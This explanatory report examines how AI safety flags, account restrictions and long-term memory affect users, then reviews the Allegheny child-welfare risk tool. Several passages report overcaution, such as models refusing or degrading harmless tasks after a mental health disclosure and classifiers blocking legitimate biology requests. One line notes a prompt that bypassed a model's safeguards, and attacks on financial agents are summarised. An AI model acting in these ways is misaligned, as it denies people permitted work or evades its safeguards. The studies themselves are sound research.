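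The chance that any gap between flags lasts at least W days is e^(−rW), so it takes e^(rW) gaps on average to get one that long. Each gap lasts 1/r days on average, which gives a total of e^(rW)/r. But the restriction ends W days into the final gap, when that gap has on average another 1/r days to run. Subtracting those days gives the expected length of the restriction:

(e^(rW) − 1) / r

The table uses W = 7.

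| False flags per day (r) | Roughly how often | Chance that the next 7 days are clear | Expected length of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Once in 100 days | 93 percent | 7 days |
| 0.08 | Once in 12 or 13 days | 57 percent | 9 days |
| 0.4 | Twice in 5 days | 6 percent | 39 days |
| 0.8 | 4 times in 5 days | 0.4 percent | 337 days |

The seven-day rule works almost exactly as intended for someone who gets a false flag every few months. At 0.8 flags a day, the restriction lasts nearly a year, about 36 times as long as at 0.08 flags a day. Expiry therefore protects ordinary users far better than people whose honest work resembles misuse.

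Small changes in a filter can matter just as much to a specialist. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI and found that they refused 82.9 percent of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. If a biologist sent 20 such requests a day and every wrong refusal counted as a flag, the rate would rise from 0.2 flags a day to 0.94, and the expected restriction from 15 days to more than two years. OpenAI has not said that refusals count as flags, and the test questions differ from a biologist's normal requests.

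Real flags would also come in clusters. Someone whose flags all came from a two-week project would be unrestricted a week after it ended, however many flags they got. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, might get a flag every working day. A weekend is too short to clear the restriction, so it would last until the tester took a week off.

As with safety summaries, these checks could create a feedback loop. When OpenAI withholds an answer, it advises the user to try a narrower request. OpenAI has not published whether it counts these retries as risky activity. If it does, following the advice would extend the restriction. Checking every request also creates more chances for a false flag.

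Shortening the window to W = 1 would cut the expected restriction at 0.8 flags a day from 337 days to about a day and a half, but an attacker could then clear the restriction by stopping for a day. Trusted Access could avoid this problem if it reduced false flags as well as refusals for people with a known legitimate purpose. Students and independent researchers, who find it hardest to qualify, would still depend on expiry.

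### Restricting the request instead of the account

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safeguard that applies to individual requests. When a safety classifier flags a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends that request to Opus 5, a less capable model. The document describes no effect on the user's other requests. Anthropic may still keep a record of the flag, since it stores safety scores for flagged chats for years.

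Under this design, the harm from false flags is proportional to their number. Someone with 0.8 false flags a day would get five or six weaker answers a week, and their other work would be unaffected. OpenAI also offers a weaker model, Luna, but users decide whether to resend a request to it.

A classifier that doesn't use a user's history has to be strict with everyone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. But Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional researchers in those fields got weaker answers even if they had no record of misuse. Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life scientists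 access to other Claude models with looser restrictions.

For biology, this approach is fairer to users who are refused by mistake, because they lose only that answer. It is less suited to hacking, where many requests that are each acceptable may add up to an attack.

### Scores that add up within a conversation

One compromise is to keep a risk score only for the length of a conversation. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for AI agents that handle financial tasks. The system gives each new message a rating between 0 and 1. The risk score then becomes either that rating or 0.7 times the previous score, whichever is larger, so it fades unless something suspicious happens again.

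For example, a message with coercive or urgent wording scores 0.85, above the 0.5 at which the system labels the conversation unsafe. After two harmless messages, the total falls to 0.42, which counts as uncertain. After four, it falls to 0.20, and the system no longer warns the agent about the conversation.

The score can no longer fall during a session once a user refers to something the system cannot find support for, claims to be in a test mode, or gives an approval code that does not exist. This rule is meant to stop attackers from waiting until suspicion has worn off. It could also penalize an honest bank employee whose genuine approval code was missing from the records. The damage is limited because the score ends with the session, and because the agent receives the reasons for the suspicion and can still approve the request.

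Jia and colleagues tested the system on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.3 to 15.0 percent, while the agent's approvals of legitimate cases fell only from 41.1 to 39.3 percent. Two other safeguards let through even fewer attacks but cut approvals of legitimate cases to 8.4 percent. The comparison tested the system as a whole, so it does not establish whether the ratchet was necessary. The agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models.

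*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tracks how far a conversation drifts from its original subject, how much sensitive information it has gathered and whether the model is becoming more willing to comply. On the paper's revised test set, a simple weighted sum of these three signals scored a risky conversation higher than a harmless one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A trained version reached about 92 percent on 972 conversations drawn from human-written attacks and ordinary chats.

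They also found that in an older dataset, every risky conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had only one. A program that only counted messages could therefore separate them perfectly without detecting any danger. A trigger based on the number of flagged requests could similarly mistake a busy professional for a persistent attacker.

On the same 972 conversations, Qwen3Guard, an openly available safety model that reads the whole transcript, scored 99.7 percent. Rereading the transcript takes more computing power than updating a number, but it keeps the context that might explain a suspicious message. For an account with months of history, it would also mean searching through far more of the user's private conversations.

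## Experiments on what models do with information about a user

A mistaken note or flag matters to a user mainly because it can change the answers they get. Researchers can measure this by giving a model the same request with and without a fact about the user. Apart from OpenAI's tests of its own safety summaries, the experiments described here used ordinary personal details, not warnings that someone may be dangerous. They found that an irrelevant detail can make some models complete less of a harmless task, although the effect varies widely between models. They also found that assistants store details users never asked them to keep, and that mistakes often go uncorrected.

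### One sentence about mental health

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether models treat a user differently after the user mentions a mental health condition. The experiment used AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search over several steps. Each task has a harmful and a harmless version.

Yildirim ran both versions on eight models under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the task. In the second, it also received a short biography of a project coordinator who liked reading, films and occasional travel. The third added "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. GPT-4o then scored how much of the task each model had completed.

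On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 62.3 percent with no description to 55.7 percent with the biography and 51.9 percent with the disclosure. Claude Opus 4.5's scores in the same three conditions were 59.5, 50.7 and 44.6 percent. More than half of each drop came from the biography, which contained nothing sensitive. The table separates the two effects for all eight models.

| Model | Change after adding the biography (points) | Further change after adding the disclosure (points) |
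|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.6 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −8.8 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +1.4 | −3.6 |

The evidence for the disclosure effect is weaker than it appears in the table. When eight models are tested at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a one-in-three chance that luck alone will produce at least one apparent effect. After Yildirim corrected for this, the four largest drops after the biography remained statistically significant, but none of the drops after the disclosure did.

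The disclosure may still have had an effect, since all eight scores fell after it. If it made no difference and the models' results were independent, all eight scores would move in the same direction about once in 128 tries. The models attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent, and chance would produce this pattern more often than that. The pattern still fits a small effect better than no effect.

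Yildirim also compared the mental health disclosure with disclosures of a chronic health condition and a physical disability on three of the models. Neither alternative reliably changed scores on harmless tasks. In this smaller analysis, the mental health effects for DeepSeek 3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But these were the same drops of 3.6 and 5.0 points as before, and they were significant only because the correction covered three models instead of eight. The result therefore does not count as a second confirmation, though it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

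Refusals explain part of the lower scores. With no description of the user, Opus refused 49 of the 176 harmless tasks. It refused 67 with the biography and 81 with the disclosure. GPT-5.2's refusals barely changed between the biography and the disclosure, so its further drop in score seems to come mostly from doing worse on the tasks it attempted. Users might never notice slightly worse work, though they would notice a refusal.

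Extra caution was sometimes useful. DeepSeek's score on harmful tasks fell from 38.9 percent with no description to 29.2 percent with the full description. But the disclosure alone didn't reliably reduce harmful work in any model, and a short prompt designed to bypass safeguards eliminated DeepSeek's refusals under every description.

The cause is unclear. A model may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a safety filter may react to the words, or any extra text may distract the model from its task. Distraction would explain why an ordinary biography also lowered scores. Yildirim put the description in the request itself, so the results may not apply to a memory system that supplies it separately. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

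*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which answers became less complete when researchers described the user as a layperson instead of a physician, as less educated, or as a non-native speaker. Like Yildirim, those researchers put the information in the prompt.

A needless refusal can matter a great deal to someone looking for support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated examples of refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. Both averages are close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences. Still, the survey suggests that developers shouldn't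 assume a refusal is harmless just because it is cautious.

### Memories in the wrong conversation

An assistant with long-term memory has to decide which stored facts matter to the current question. In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 500 invented cases, each containing a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and a good answer would ignore them. Another 200 paired a question that called for an objective answer with memories of the user's beliefs or self-image. In the remaining 100, the model needed the memories to answer well.

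| What the model should do | Median failure rate of 18 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore memories from an unrelated subject | 53 percent | 4 percent | 91 percent |
| Stay objective despite stored beliefs | 97.8 percent | 59 percent | 100 percent |
| Use relevant memories | 16.5 percent | 2 percent | 59 percent |

These failure rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and, on the first two tests, counted a model as failing if even one of three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent, a failure rate of 53 percent would mean that about 22 percent of individual answers were bad. But the memories did contribute to the failures. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, models misused unrelated memories 2 to 12 times less often.

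The variation between models is encouraging, since GPT-5.2 misused unrelated memories in only 4 percent of cases, but GPT-5.2 still failed 59 percent of the cases involving beliefs. Reinforcing a user's beliefs creates a different danger from excessive caution. If an assistant remembers that a user thinks their neighbours are plotting against them and answers as though this were true, it could make a dangerous situation worse.

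Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to filter out irrelevant memories before they reached the model. One filter passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At its strictest setting, it reduced the average failure rate from 50 percent to zero with unrelated memories and from 88 to 14 percent in cases involving beliefs. But the models then failed in 97 percent of the cases that required a memory, up from 20 percent.

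The same trade-off would apply to safety notes. A strict filter could hide an earlier threat when it was relevant, while a loose one could bring up an old suspicion in an innocent chat. Similar wording is also a poor guide to danger, because a nurse's question about overdoses resembles a stored note about suicide whether or not the nurse is at risk.

Even a relevant memory can influence a model's answer too much. Cahyono tested whether a stored preference for short answers would make models leave out important information. The test used 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator during rain when the user has an attached garage. A good answer must include the critical facts, in this case the danger of carbon monoxide.

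With no stored preference, the models left out at least one critical fact in between 4 and 16 percent of answers. After Cahyono added a line that the user "prefers short, simple answers", the share rose in all five models, including from 4 to 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna, from 4 to 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between 78 and 96 percent of these incomplete answers didn't indicate that anything was missing. The omissions were avoidable even in short answers, since Gemini included a safety warning about the generator in a 23-word answer.

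Cahyono then compared two remedies in cases where the model's memory described the user as anxious and the user asked it to keep things simple. An instruction never to omit critical information mainly made models admit that they had left something out. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile restored more of the missing information in four of the five models.

A similar order might work for safety notes. The assistant could first draft the answer it would give anyone, then decide which parts, if any, the note justifies withholding. This would make it easier to check whether the assistant had also withheld ordinary medical advice because of a note about violence.

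### How a remark becomes a stored trait

ChatGPT saves most of its memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT records that 80 volunteers had obtained under European privacy law and donated. Of the 2,050 saved memories in the records, only 4 percent followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "store", and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96 percent unprompted. Their keyword search could have missed requests phrased in other words, so the true share of requested memories may be higher.

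The researchers found psychological information in 52 percent of the memories, including one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Nearly three quarters of those memories recorded something the user wanted, so the figure sounds more intrusive than it is. Only about 7 percent of all memories described an emotion. Among participants with saved memories, 35 percent had at least one containing health information, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless users ask. GPT-4o classified the memories, and human reviewers agreed with it only 73 percent of the time on personal data, so the health figure is approximate.

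Dash and colleagues judged that 84 percent of the memories had direct support in what the user had written. Roughly 330 did not, though some of those may still have been correct guesses. Even a memory with direct support can mislead if it turns a passing mood into a lasting description.

Cahyono tested how often models record a user's passing remark in their notes. In a chat about something unrelated, such as organising a garage, a simulated user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote notes for future use. Three of the five models recorded the remark every time, GPT-6 Luna did so 99 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 78 percent. One of Luna's notes described the user as someone who "gets anxious easily" and advised gentle language, with no mention that this came from one conversation.

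Models readily turned a remark into a trait, but the evidence that the trait made their later answers worse is limited. With these notes in memory, four of the five models left out critical facts more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But part of that increase came from having any notes from an earlier chat. When the comparison was with notes from the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

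The same kind of generalisation could do more damage in a safety note. A model could summarise one message as "said on Sunday that life felt pointless" or as "is suicidal", but only the first shows a later model how old and limited the evidence is. OpenAI describes its safety summaries as factual and time-limited, which suggests it is trying to avoid this problem. Cahyono used a generic instruction for writing notes, so a more careful one might produce fewer sweeping descriptions.

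### What happens to mistakes

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied whether incorrect information stays in an assistant's memory. The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from US census records, such as age, occupation and disability. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that added a summary of every conversation to its memory. After every fifth conversation, the model tried to infer the user's attributes from the whole record.

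Only about 3 percent of responses used an incorrect detail from an earlier conversation. Memory also made the assistant more helpful and reduced the share of responses that relied on unfounded guesses. But once a mistake reappeared, it often persisted. The table shows what happened to those mistakes in two versions of the experiment. Users could say what they liked in one version, while in the other the researchers told them not to state or confirm their attributes and blocked messages that did.

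| Outcome for incorrect details the assistant reused | Users could speak freely | Users avoided stating attributes |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrected the mistake | 31 percent | 3 percent |
| The new summary recorded the mistake without a correction | 45 percent | 68 percent |
| The model inferred the same wrong detail at the next check | 33 percent | 52 percent |

The next check was at most five conversations later, so these figures show that errors can persist for a while, but not that they become permanent. They also show the weakness of relying on users to correct a profile. Even when the assistant used a wrong detail in conversation with them, the simulated users who could speak freely corrected fewer than a third of the mistakes.

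Users who wanted privacy had more trouble correcting a wrong inference, because they usually had to reveal the true answer to replace it. Declining to discuss a subject could make the record less accurate. For users without a disability, the model's inferences about disability were correct 86 percent of the time when the user hadn't declined to discuss it and 74 percent when the user had. The simulated users chose when to decline, so the refusal may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an assistant could make the same kind of mistake if it treated a user's silence about a weapon or suicidal thoughts as evidence of them.

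Kaneko and colleagues found a feedback loop in which mentions of an attribute led to more mentions of it. When they edited out the assistant's references to an attribute for ten conversations, users revealed it less often, and the reduction was about twice as large as expected if each reference affected only the user's next message. The summaries carry this loop from one conversation to the next.

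The researchers largely stopped the loop with a short instruction telling the assistant not to mention or assume personal attributes unless the user brought them up. In tests on two models, the share of responses that mentioned or assumed such attributes unprompted fell from 54 to 12 percent. The model could infer no more about users than it could without memory, and its answers remained just as helpful. An assistant that uses a safety note without mentioning it also prevents the loop, but it gives the user no chance to object.

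An assistant can use outdated information from memory even after a user corrects it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that used an old postcode from its memory although the current email thread contained the correction. In another case, an assistant combined two employees' severance payments into a general range, then promised a third employee a specific amount that no email supported.

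These examples come from a study of how errors change as memory grows. The researchers gave assistants an increasingly long history of emails, memos and appointments, then repeated the same 40 test requests at regular intervals. They counted an error only if the assistant handled the request safely without memory and the unsafe content matched something it had stored.

Errors generally became more common as the history grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, memory systems that searched widely through old material eventually made errors on 30 to 50 percent of the test requests. A system that favoured recent material often stayed between 10 and 20 percent. The researchers selected requests that had already caused errors in a trial run, so these rates are much higher than an office should expect. Randomly chosen requests produced fewer errors but showed the same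 upward trend.

Systems that relied heavily on summaries also tended to make more errors than those that retrieved the original text. Safety summaries therefore call for caution, because condensing several conversations can mix up who said what. The results also support expiry dates, since the system that favoured recent material got only slightly worse over time.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a program to catch these errors by checking the retrieved memories before the assistant answered. It caught 97 percent of the errors in the medical simulation and 98 percent in the university one, but judging by its overall scores, roughly half its warnings were false. A company could use such a program to send doubtful cases for another check, but the program is not accurate enough to decide alone which memories to trust.

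Deleting a mistake may not remove it completely either. In *ForgetMeNot*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20 percent less personal information than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still revealed some details. These included information about health and self-harm, which could be especially damaging in a mistaken risk profile.

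None of these studies followed real users over months to see whether an early wrong inference persisted. Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot with eight people, who left 80 percent of the assistant's references to their personal details uncorrected. But the researchers didn't record the true details, so they couldn't tell how often the assistant was right. Dash and colleagues had the stored memories of real users but compared them with what those users had typed, which may have included jokes or fiction.

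A more informative study could ask volunteers to mark each stored memory as true or false, then collect their records again six months later and test whether the false memories still affected answers. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's cooperation to study safety summaries this way, because users cannot open them.

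## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. For each report, the tool calculates a risk score from the county's records about the family. It stops counting some facts after a few months or years but counts others for life.

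### A call to the hotline

A teacher calls the county's hotline because a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry. According to a summary of research on the tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), the call screener confirms the details with the teacher, checks them against official records and adds anyone else in the household. The software then looks up every name in the county's Data Warehouse, which combines records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and other public services. It uses these records to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

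The screener's options depend on the score and the children's ages:

| Score | Children | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | | The number | None; staff decide |

Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. If the county investigates, a different worker, who never sees the score, visits the family. The investigation may end there, or the county may open a case to provide services. In the most serious cases, a judge may order the child removed from home.

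The tool covers reports that the county can choose whether to investigate, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), these make up about 82 percent of the total. The tool does not affect reports of physical or sexual abuse, because state law requires the county to investigate all of them.

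The developers ranked children in reports from 2010 to 2014 by their estimated chance of removal, then divided them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance of removal is as high as that of the top 5 percent of those children, not that removal is almost certain.

### How the tool has changed

The county used the first version until November 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick et al., 2019), a report on the second version, describes the first as a combination of two models. One predicted removal from home, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county had decided not to investigate. The screener saw whichever score was higher.

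The developers dropped the second model, which predicted new reports, partly because repeated reports were a poor sign of danger. Parents fighting over custody might repeatedly call the hotline about each other, and each call would help confirm the model's prediction. Black children were also most overrepresented at the reporting stage, so the model would tend to give them higher scores. The county had spent two years using a score that could reflect how often people complained about a family.

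The second version added birth records and the allegation itself. It left out data on welfare benefits and most mental health diagnoses because the agencies supplying that data had changed how they recorded it. A third version, in use by 2023, included diagnoses again. The county has also expanded the low-risk default, which originally applied only to scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least 12 and now covers many more families.

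The county still uses the tool, according to its website. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a survey that found child welfare agencies in 11 states using predictive models in 2021. In 2022, Oregon dropped its own tool, which was inspired by Allegheny's.

### What the score predicts

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model was trained to predict court-ordered removal from home within two years of the report, which is an imperfect measure of harm because serious neglect can go undiscovered and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

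The difference matters more because some families have much more contact than others with people who might report them, so removals can miss a larger share of dangerous homes in some groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 families, all of whom have just had a first report. In each group, 20 families will go through a crisis over the next two years that would lead a judge to remove a child if the county found out. Parents in the first group regularly see probation officers and staff at public clinics, so the county learns of 15 of the 20 crises there, but only 5 in the second group.

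The records would show a removal rate of 15 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second. A model trained on them would predict three times the risk for parents who had contact with probation or a public clinic, although parents in both groups behaved the same way. This error, called label contamination, occurs when the label reflects what an institution did as well as what the person did.

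Closer attention to a family can raise or lower its score. If neighbours often report a family over trivial matters, a smaller share of those reports will end in removal, which could lower the estimated risk for each report. The direction of the error depends on whether the extra attention uncovers real crises or produces more false alarms.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that the model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying danger. To test this, they compared the scores with records from the hospital that treats most of the county's children. The table shows the odds of each type of hospital visit after a high-risk report divided by the odds after other reports, so a value of 1 would mean no difference.

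| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury linked to abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or attempted suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer, as a comparison | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The link between higher scores and injuries is good evidence that the score reflects some real danger, because hospital staff treat injuries whether or not the county is watching the family. Deaths and near-deaths were also more common among children with higher scores. But the link with injuries was weaker for Black children. This would be expected if their scores depended more on official attention, but it could also have other causes, such as a higher injury rate among Black children with lower scores.

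The cancer comparison also raises the possibility that the score partly reflects poor health or frequent use of hospitals. Neglect does not cause childhood cancer, so a score that measured only danger at home should have no connection with it. Vaithianathan and colleagues found no strong connection for children overall, but among children who were not Black, high-risk reports predicted cancer visits about as well as they predicted visits for abuse-related injuries. Cancer is rare, so this estimate is imprecise.

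Comparing the tool's predictions with actual removals cannot reveal this kind of problem, because the same problem may affect the removals. On test data, about 48 percent of the reports that the second version would have marked as high-risk led to a removal within two years. The rate for the remaining reports was about 13 percent, calculated from the other published figures. The tool therefore predicts removals much better than guessing would, but these figures don't show how many of the removals were necessary.

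The developers also trained the second version only on cases that staff had chosen to investigate (45,801 of 82,211 records). This is an example of selective labels. If screeners had good reasons for dismissing the other reports, the model could not learn them.

### Could the score make itself come true?

A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can uncover problems that lead to the child's removal from home. If the county later trained a new model on that removal, the model would learn partly from the tool's own influence. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and its research partners, describes this as a feedback loop that makes the tool's accuracy hard to judge.

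The county's main safeguard is to hide the score from investigators and later caseworkers. This prevents a worker from treating an ordinary untidy kitchen as more alarming because the family scored 20. It does not remove the effect of the investigation itself, because workers can discover problems only in the homes they visit.

The developers trained the second version on reports from 2010 to 2014 and followed the children's outcomes until July 2016, the month before the county started using the tool, so the tool could not have influenced any of those removals. This rules out one form of the loop for that version, but any version trained on later outcomes would be exposed to it.

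A family's history can also feed the loop. If a high score leads to an investigation and the county opens a case, the tool's second version counts that case when it scores the next report. This effect fades because the model only counts case openings from the previous 18 months at most.

### Facts that count for life

The second version measured some parts of a family's past in two ways. One measure covered a fixed period and returned to zero when that period ended. The other recorded whether something had ever happened.

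| Part of a person's past | Measure that expires | Measure that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the child | Number in the past 90 days, 12 months or 18 months | Whether there was any earlier report |
| County jail | Months spent there in the past 1 to 3 years | Whether the person was ever there |
| Juvenile probation | Months spent on it in the past 1 to 3 years | Whether the person was ever on it |

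A "has ever" fact can change from no to yes, but never back. The model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, so a "has ever" fact with a positive weight raises the total permanently. To see the effect, suppose the model adds 0.3 if a father has ever been in jail and 0.1 for each month he spent there in the past year. Just after a four-month sentence, his record adds 0.7 to the total. A year after his release it adds 0.3, and it still adds 0.3 when he is a grandfather. (The weights are invented.)

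His family's score can still fall for other reasons, for example as earlier reports age, so the tool as a whole is not a strict ratchet. But the father can never get as low a score as an otherwise identical man who was never in jail, however well he looks after his children.

The permanent measures may also include events that prove very little. Ho and Burke report in *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* that the tool has counted contact with the criminal justice system even when the parent was a minor at the time or the contact never led to a charge or conviction. They also spoke to a mother in Los Angeles whom social workers visited after someone falsely reported that a grand piano had been thrown at her nephew, even though she did not own a piano. In the second version of Allegheny's tool, a false report like that could count as an earlier report about the child,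 because the measure counts reports whether or not investigators believed them.

The developers included "has ever" facts because they seemed to help predict whether a court would remove a child from home. The ACLU team tested this by retraining the model without them. The standard measure of accuracy is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was later removed higher than one who stayed at home. Without these facts, this chance fell from 0.739 to 0.737, or about two more mistakes in every 1,000 comparisons.

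This is a strong argument for leaving those facts out. The data already covered the recent past in detail, so keeping an old jail stay on a parent's record for life added almost nothing to the model's accuracy. However, the measure covers the whole range of scores, and accuracy could have changed more among the highest ones.

County officials reply that the tool only uses data that social workers can already look up. That is true, but a social worker who finds a 20-year-old arrest can decide it no longer matters, while the model gives it the same weight every time. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that when caseworkers elsewhere disagreed with a score, they often blamed the algorithm's overemphasis on historical data.

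### Mental health and disability

Families who use public services leave more records than families who pay for private ones. A parent who sees a therapist through a county programme may appear in the Data Warehouse, while a parent with a private therapist probably will not. The model can therefore overestimate the risk to children in poorer families.

The ACLU team found pairs of people in the county's data who differed, among the facts the model used, only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history of using behavioural health services. That history added between zero and three points to the score. Three points could move a family from 15, where staff decide freely, to 18, where the default is to investigate.

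The county defends the use of data linked to disability. *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023) quotes its explanation that the data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The county also said that it had updated the tool several times and sometimes removed such data. However, the data predict removal, which could reflect prejudice as well as danger. Traci LaLiberte, a disability researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Ho and Burke that disabled people are overrepresented in the child welfare system, but that there is no evidence that they harm their children more often.

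The journalists describe Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities. When their baby daughter stopped drinking from her bottles, they took her to hospital, where she recovered from dehydration. Child welfare officials then placed her in foster care. The Hackneys believe the tool may have singled them out, but the county will not tell them their score. Their case shows that parents cannot check whether an old diagnosis counted against them, though it does not show that the tool made a mistake.

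### One score for a whole household

A relative's past can affect a child's score in two ways. First, the model uses facts about the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other children on the report when it scores each child. Second, the software applies the highest score among the children to the whole household.

The ACLU team gives the example of three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, whose score is low, but the screener sees a high-risk household because the 15-year-old scored 18.

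There is a reasonable argument for considering every child in the household. Even before it introduced the tool, the county required staff to assess all of them, and a neglectful parent can endanger a child whom nobody mentioned on the phone. But staff could consider every child without reducing them all to one number. If the screener saw separate scores of 5, 10 and 18, they would know that the 18 was for the teenager, who might need a different kind of help.

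Using the highest score also makes high scores more common. Scores of 18 to 20 cover about 15 percent of individual children's records, but the second version's high-risk protocol applied to 24 percent of reports. The more people a report names, the more likely one of them has a record. If each person independently had a 20 percent chance of having been in jail, at least one would have a jail record in 36 percent of groups of two and 67 percent of groups of five.

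### Which families get high scores

The ACLU team compared households that included at least one Black person with other households, using the county's data on reports from 2010 to 2014.

| Share of households | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has been in the county jail | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| Someone has been on juvenile probation | 27 percent | 9 percent |
| High-risk under the tool's rules | 33 percent | 20 percent |
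| High-risk, among reports naming five or more people | 47.4 percent | 30 percent |

The household rule appears to be an important cause of the difference in high-risk labels. When the researchers compared children's individual scores, Black and other families had similar shares at every level except 1 and 20. The gap widened considerably when everyone in a household was given its highest score. Household size does not fully explain this, because Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

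The "has ever" facts contributed less. Without them, the gap among reports naming five or more people narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Removing them would be worthwhile because it would barely reduce accuracy, but most of the gap would remain.

The county's strongest reply is that the racial gap in actual investigations narrowed after it introduced the tool. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) compared the change in that gap with the change among reports that the tool did not affect. According to the county's research summary, the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among the families investigated, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

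Two of the study's three authors developed the tool, but Stanford University researchers found changes in the same direction in a separate evaluation. They estimated that the gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent and the gap in removals disappeared. Neither result was statistically significant, and the pandemic and changes to other policies make the comparison harder to interpret.

These findings can be true even if the tool flags Black families more often. Before 2016, screeners investigated high-risk Black children more often than white children with similar scores. The new default encouraged them to investigate both. This made treatment more equal among families with the same score, but it couldn't correct a score that was too high because of a contaminated label. Screeners also reduced the racial gap through the ways they disagreed with the tool, so the results reflect both the tool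 and the screeners' decisions.

The county can argue that the tool improved on screeners' earlier, inconsistent decisions. Before the tool, they investigated almost half of the reports it would have scored as lowest-risk and dismissed a quarter of those it would have scored as highest-risk. But this comparison partly assumes that the tool's scores are right. Even if the tool was an improvement, the county could probably have had most of the benefit without permanent facts or a single household score.

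### Almost nine times more likely

An audit of a child-risk system in Latin America found a much stronger pattern of suspicion by association. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe the audit, which their organisation, Eticas, completed in 2020. The system uses 280 facts to score 3.9 million children, and each month it suggests alerts for the 5 percent with the highest scores. Eticas cannot name the country for legal reasons, and the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

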